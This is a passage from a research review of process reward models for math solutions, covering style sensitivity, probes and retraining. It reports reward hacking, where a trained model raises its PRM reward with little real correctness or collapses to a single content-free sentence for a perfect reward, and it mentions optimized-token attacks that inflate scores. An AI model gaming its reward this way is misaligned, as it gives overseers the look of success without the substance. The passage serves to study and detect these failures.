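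With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the model had learned, the researchers tested it on the following year's problems, then had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43%, of the gain. The researchers attribute this share to style and the other 57% to content.

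The 43% is a rough estimate. Rewording can lower a score for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, for instance by making the text clumsy. Rewording solutions generated before training would measure this effect. The true share could also be higher, because rewording preserves many surface features, such as the number of steps and the use of equations. The remaining 57% is very unlikely to reflect better mathematics, since almost all the answers were still wrong.

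These results may be consistent with the small effects of rewording in the editing experiments, because a score can be stable across the usual ways of writing a solution and still rise sharply for unusual ones that only an optimizer finds. Model size may also matter, since the editing experiments used Skywork's 7B PRM and the training used the 1.5B version. The paper also reports that attacks with optimized token sequences greatly inflated the scores of the smaller Skywork model but had little or no success against the larger one or Qwen's PRM.

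With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward, training failed differently. The model being trained learned to write only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%.

A perfect detector of wrong steps would also give the sentence a high score, because it contains no errors, so this result doesn't show that the PRM fails to detect errors. When the reward is the lowest step score, each additional step can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged, so the safest strategy is to stop before making any claim. The problem is using an error detector as the whole reward. Adding a reward for a correct final answer would remove the incentive to stop early, whether or not the PRM's scores depend on style.

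### Extra steps, new orders and confident words

*EST-PRM* covers changes to the structure of a solution as well as its wording. The researchers generated solutions to 1,000 problems and had a language model insert an error into the middle of about half of them. They then made three kinds of change that should leave the final answer intact: adding redundant steps, reordering independent steps, and inserting confident expressions such as "clearly" and "by definition".

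They measured the correlation between a PRM's score for the whole solution and the correctness of the final answer, before and after each change. The table gives the original correlation and how much it fell.

| PRM | Original correlation | Extra steps | New order | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
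| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

A fifth PRM, from the RLHFlow project, started with a correlation of only 0.100, so there was little for the changes to damage.

Extra steps also raised the scores Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave to 47.6% of solutions by more than 10%. Because the paper's analysis averages step scores to get a solution's score, such increases can occur without a preference for length, even if the PRM scores every step perfectly. For example, if a flawed solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, its average is 0.5. Adding two true but redundant steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 3.8/6, or 0.63, an increase of 27%. A flawless solution with 0.9 at every step stays at 0.9, so the gap between flawed and flawless solutions narrows and the correlation falls.

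If the researchers had used the lowest step score, the flawed solution would have stayed at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues multiply this PRM's step scores to rank solutions, and further scores below 1 can only lower the product. The result for extra steps may therefore reflect averaging more than the PRM.

The new orders are a fairer test of the PRM itself, but some of them damaged the reasoning. Experts judged 11.3% of a sample of the reordered solutions invalid. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would have become invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 for any reason, so some invalid solutions probably remained in the test. A good PRM should have lowered their scores, which could explain part of the drop in correlation for the Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B received the same solutions and its correlation fell by only 0.035, so the other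 two probably do depend on step order to some extent.

Of the three edits, adding confident words is the purest change of style, and it had the smallest effect. It lowered the correlation by at most 0.020, close to the 0.012 drop that neutral filler text caused for the Math-Shepherd PRM. But it raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by more than 10% in 13.9% of solutions. Because this threshold is relative, a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.60, so many of these increases may have been too small to change which step the PRM flags.

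## Comparing internal evidence with behavioural tests

Testing a PRM with both a correctness probe and an error-localization benchmark, such as ProcessBench, can produce four combinations of results, each with more than one explanation.

| | Scores locate the first error | Scores miss the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads correctness | The score uses correctness, or one confound drives both results | The score doesn't use the information, the threshold is badly placed, or the PRM estimates success probability |
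| Probe fails | The information is coded nonlinearly, the probe used the wrong token or layer, or the score relies on a surface feature | The information is absent, or both tests failed to detect it |

### Readable but not located

Ordinary language models sometimes represent information that they don't use in their output. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it picked a wrong one, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. The model computes its output from that same layer, so the information was available but the output weights didn't use it. Similarly, a PRM could represent whether a step is correct without its scoring head using that information.

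*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar claim about reasoning errors, on weaker evidence. Its linear probe detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but four kinds of intervention failed to correct them, and the paper concludes that the signal has no causal role. The probe already reached 0.79 after the first step, before any error had appeared in the text, so part of the signal probably reflects the difficulty of the problem. One intervention, patching hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones, made the output incoherent and cut accuracy to 0%, so its failure doesn't show whether the model uses the signal.

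For a PRM, three checks can separate the explanations without retraining its layers. First, the researcher can choose a new threshold using separate problems. If the scores then locate errors about as well as the probe does, the old threshold was at fault. Second, if a new threshold doesn't help, the researcher can train a new scoring head on the same hidden states. If that helps, the old head wasn't using the information. Third, the researcher can sample continuations from the wrong steps that the PRM missed. If 80% of them succeed and the PRM's score is 0.8, the PRM is accurate about success probability. Li and colleagues, for example, define a step's quality as this probability, not as its correctness.

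### PRISM and the lenient threshold

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that PRMs accept too many wrong steps because their training labels are mostly positive. In the human-labelled data of Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a faulty solution usually contains several correct steps before its error.

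This imbalance can make a threshold of 0.5 too lenient. A PRM trained with cross-entropy learns to estimate the probability that a step is right. If nothing in the step indicates whether it is right, the best estimate is the overall share of right steps, 0.73. If the step has a feature that is twice as common in wrong steps as in right ones, the estimate falls only to 0.58, and the step still passes. To score below 0.5, a step needs evidence that is at least 2.7 times as common in wrong steps as in right ones. A PRM can therefore rank steps fairly well and still accept most of the wrong ones.

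Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fits this description. On PRMBench, the benchmark of errors that GPT-4o wrote into correct solutions, it accepted 95% of the right steps but also 69% of the wrong ones (about 9,100 of 13,100).

Agrawal and colleagues retrained this PRM with a method they call PRISM, which compares two possible next steps after the same problem and earlier steps. If $r^+$ is the score of the right step and $r^-$ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

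$$L = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give the same loss as 0.45 and 0.40, whereas cross-entropy would heavily penalize the 0.80 as a high score on a wrong step.

The researchers formed about 26,000 pairs from the human labels. They expanded the set to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong choices for the current position. In the pen problem, "50 − 36 = 14, so the change is £14" would count as a wrong next step if the solution had not yet worked out the £36. They discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher and trained on the rest from easiest to hardest, starting with the widest score differences. The main run used 132,000 pairs. The table gives results on PRMBench in per cent.

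| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| Comparison loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1 | 12.7 |

Label imbalance does not easily explain the result of the cross-entropy run. Each pair contains one right step and one wrong step, so training on pairs should have corrected a bias caused by too many positive labels, but it lowered the acceptance of wrong steps by only 2.3 points. The 73.1% figure also comes from data that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did not train on. Zhang and colleagues used their own labels, although these probably contain a similar surplus of right steps because they deleted everything after the first error.

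Much of PRISM's improvement looks like the effect of a stricter threshold, because it accepts fewer wrong steps but also rejects three times as many right ones. For a rough estimate of that effect, suppose that the scores of right and wrong steps follow normal curves of equal width on a suitable scale. Raising the original PRM's threshold until it rejected 12.7% of right steps would then cut its acceptance of wrong steps to roughly 48%, almost the same as PRISM's 47.1%. Real scores may not follow normal curves, and Agrawal and colleagues report that PRISM makes fewer errors than the original across a range of thresholds. The retraining may therefore have improved the ranking of steps too, but the 22-point drop in acceptance of wrong steps overstates that improvement.

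The results on ProcessBench suggest the same. The table gives values in per cent before and after retraining.

| Data set | Errors located | Flawless solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |

The retrained PRM located more errors but also raised more false alarms, so F1 barely changed on the first two data sets and fell on the third.

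PRISM's success would not show that the original PRM already represented the errors it missed, because retraining changes the layers as well as the head and may have taught the PRM to detect something new. The PRMBench category scores suggest that it did. After the last round of training, the score had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular reasoning and from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing conditions. The score for contradictions between steps was almost unchanged, at 67.5, and the score for false statements made with confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6. The gains are largest for steps that are out of place in the argument, which the pairs with later steps would teach the PRM to detect. Those pairs may also have taught it a surface cue, since later steps more often contain phrases such as "so the answer is".

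A researcher could find out what the original PRM represented by freezing all of its layers and training only a new head on the same pairs. If the new head located more errors than the original head did at its best threshold, the last hidden state must already have contained the extra information.

### Located but not readable

A linear scoring head is itself a linear probe on the last hidden state, so if it can separate right steps from wrong ones, another linear probe on that state can too. If a new probe fails at the same layer and token, the researcher has probably fitted it badly, for instance on too few steps. A failure at an earlier layer shows only that the information is not yet linearly readable there.

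The two-layer head of Zhang and colleagues' PRM can use information that isn't linearly accessible in its input. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that low probe accuracy can mean either that a model hasn't captured the information or that the information isn't linearly accessible. In this PRM, a researcher can distinguish the two by probing the output of the head's first layer. The second layer computes the score linearly from that output, so if the score separates right from wrong steps, a linear probe can separate them there too.

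The two tests can also disagree because they use different data. Suppose the wrong steps in a benchmark are worded more hesitantly than the right ones, and a PRM scores well by detecting that wording. If its hidden states contained no information about correctness, a probe would fail when fitted to data where hesitant wording is equally common in right and wrong steps. The probe result would then be a more accurate guide to what the PRM represents than the benchmark score.

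### When both tests succeed or both fail

Both tests can give good results when the probe and the PRM detect only a single surface cue and check no mathematics. In an invented example, a language model inserts errors into correct solutions, and a certain phrase appears in 80% of the altered steps but only 5% of the others. A probe that detects only the phrase has an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.75/2, or about 0.88. A PRM that flags every step with the phrase finds an error at step 5 if the phrase appears there and in none of the four earlier steps, which happens 65% of the time (0.80 × 0.95⁴).

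*EST-PRM* tries to prevent such traces by using the same language model to write the solutions and insert the errors. A manual review of 200 altered solutions found that 98% had kept the original tone and formatting. That check would catch an obvious change of style, but not a small difference in word frequencies that a probe could learn. A text-only classifier trained to distinguish altered steps from unaltered ones would be a stricter check. *EST-PRM* also instructs the model to place each error exactly in the middle of the solution. This does no harm in the paper's own experiments, which score whole solutions, but if someone reused the data to test localization, the error could be found from its position alone.

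When a probe and a behavioural test both fail, a shared fault is often a better explanation than missing information. Noisy labels, for example, lower both results. If 20% of the labels in a balanced data set are wrong at random, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores only 0.68, and a PRM that judged every step correctly would agree with only 80% of the labels.

How researchers divide the text into steps can also affect both tests. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that most methods split solutions at line breaks or similar markers, and that PRMs sometimes penalize a valid partial step because the cut came at an awkward place. Researchers usually take the probe's hidden state at the same cut. If "12 × 3 =" ends one step and "38" begins the next, neither the score nor the probe at the end of the first step can detect the error, because the wrong answer hasn't appeared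 yet.

### The apparent conflict over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

Two studies of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B seem to contradict each other. Dontsov and colleagues conclude from their probes and SAEs that the model relies on style more than on mathematical content. *Reward Under Attack* found that rewording a solution lowered its score by only 0.01 on average. The standard deviation of the change was 0.03, so large rises and falls can't have cancelled out. At most about 1% of the solutions could have shifted by 0.3 or more.

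The studies used different kinds of text. *Reward Under Attack* edited solutions from ProcessBench, which are mostly short and orderly. Dontsov and colleagues drew their conclusion about style from long reasoning traces. Their printed examples, which all evaluate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, show how large the difference is. NuminaMath-7B gives six numbered steps. It correctly finds that the 50 pairs add up to −50, then adds 100, which the pairs already include, and gets 50. Qwen3-8B gets the correct answer, −50, in a rambling trace full of remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" The PRM's scores for steps like these would show whether it scores orderly errors higher than untidy but correct reasoning. Stable scores on reworded versions of an orderly solution are weak evidence on this question.

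The studies also measured different things. Dontsov and colleagues found features that are active on traces, whereas *Reward Under Attack* measured changes in the score, so both results could be true even of the same text. Running the released SAEs on the solutions before and after rewording would take little compute and would show how much the activity of the formatting features changes. If it changes a lot while the score stays the same, the PRM doesn't use those features on ordinary solutions. If it hardly changes, the rewording didn't test whether the PRM uses them.

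The activity of these features probably hardly changes, because they mostly respond to format and the edits changed words. The division into steps, which is also part of the format, differed between the studies. Dontsov and colleagues cut the text at every blank line, so a remark such as "Wait, is that correct?" could become its own step. ProcessBench probably contains few such fragments, because a language model divided its solutions into steps. If the PRM scores fragments unreliably, as the survey's point about awkward cuts suggests, this could explain why it guides reasoning models poorly, even if it doesn't favour any style of writing.

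The findings therefore probably don't conflict. The claim that the PRM relies on style instead of content is wrong for ordinary solutions, because its scores fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question changed but barely moved when the wording changed. The claim hasn't been tested on reasoning traces. The results of *EST-PRM* don't settle it either, because the extra steps that raised many of this PRM's scores changed the structure of ordinary solutions, not their format.

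### A study that could decide

A study that tests the probe, the score and the effect of interventions on the same steps could separate these explanations. It could start with 1,000 problems, each with one solution in which people have marked the first wrong step. A person would correct that step with the smallest possible change, leaving the problem and the earlier steps as they were. A language model would then write both the wrong step and the corrected one in a plain and a polished style, which gives the four versions in the pen example. Because the same model writes all four, traces of its style can't be used to tell which steps are wrong. A second person would check that the rewriting had not changed the mathematics.

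The researchers would divide the problems before fitting anything. They could fit probes on 600 problems, use 200 to choose the layer and the thresholds, and keep 200 for the final test. All four versions of a step would stay in the same group. The researchers would train the probes on every version, so that style could not help the probes predict correctness. For comparison, they would fit the same probes to the language model the PRM was built from.

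The probe and the PRM's score would then have to locate the same first errors by the same rule, which is to flag the first step that scores below a threshold. The researchers would choose each threshold on the second group of problems, so that a lenient cutoff could not put the PRM at a disadvantage. The flawless counterpart would be the solution with the corrected step, cut off after that step. The flawed and flawless solutions would then be for the same problems, unlike in ProcessBench.

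Wrong but recoverable steps can separate correctness from success probability. The researchers could sample 64 continuations from the right and wrong versions of each step, then select pairs in which both versions lead to the correct answer about equally often. A PRM that estimates success probability should give both steps nearly the same score, while a PRM that estimates correctness should still score the right one higher. Since success depends on the model that generates the continuations, the researchers should repeat the test with a second model.

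Finally, researchers would intervene on the hidden states. In a wrong step, they would replace the value along the probe's direction with the value from the correct version of that step, then record the change in the model's raw score, before it is converted to a probability. They would repeat this for a direction that separates plain from polished steps and, as a control, for an unrelated feature that is about as active.

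The table uses invented numbers to show what three kinds of PRM might produce. The first four rows give the proportion of pairs ranked as stated, and the last two give the change in the score before squeezing.

| Measurement | Score follows correctness | Score follows style | Score follows success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe ranks right above wrong, same style | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score ranks right above wrong, same style | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
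| Same, for pairs with equal success probability | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Score ranks polished wrong above plain right | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Effect of changing correctness | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Effect of changing style | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The probe's result is the same in every column, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It would be informative only if it were much lower than that of a probe fitted to the original, unbalanced steps, because the second probe would then probably have learned the wording. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is at most about 0.035, which is small enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.56 but not 0.56 from 0.50. A real PRM would probably fall between the columns, and the two interventions would then show how much weight each property has.

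To resolve the conflict over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the researchers would run the experiment on both ordinary solutions and reasoning traces, with two kinds of style change. One would alter only the wording, and the other only the format, such as indentation, symbols and line breaks. If changing the format shifted scores on traces by 2.0 before squeezing, while the other three combinations shifted scores by less than 0.2, *Reward Under Attack* would be right about rewording ordinary solutions, and Dontsov and colleagues would be right that format influences the scores on traces. If format had little effect on traces either, the formatting features would be active but largely unused. If it had a large effect on ordinary solutions too, the rewording tests would have missed a weakness that affects the PRM's normal use.
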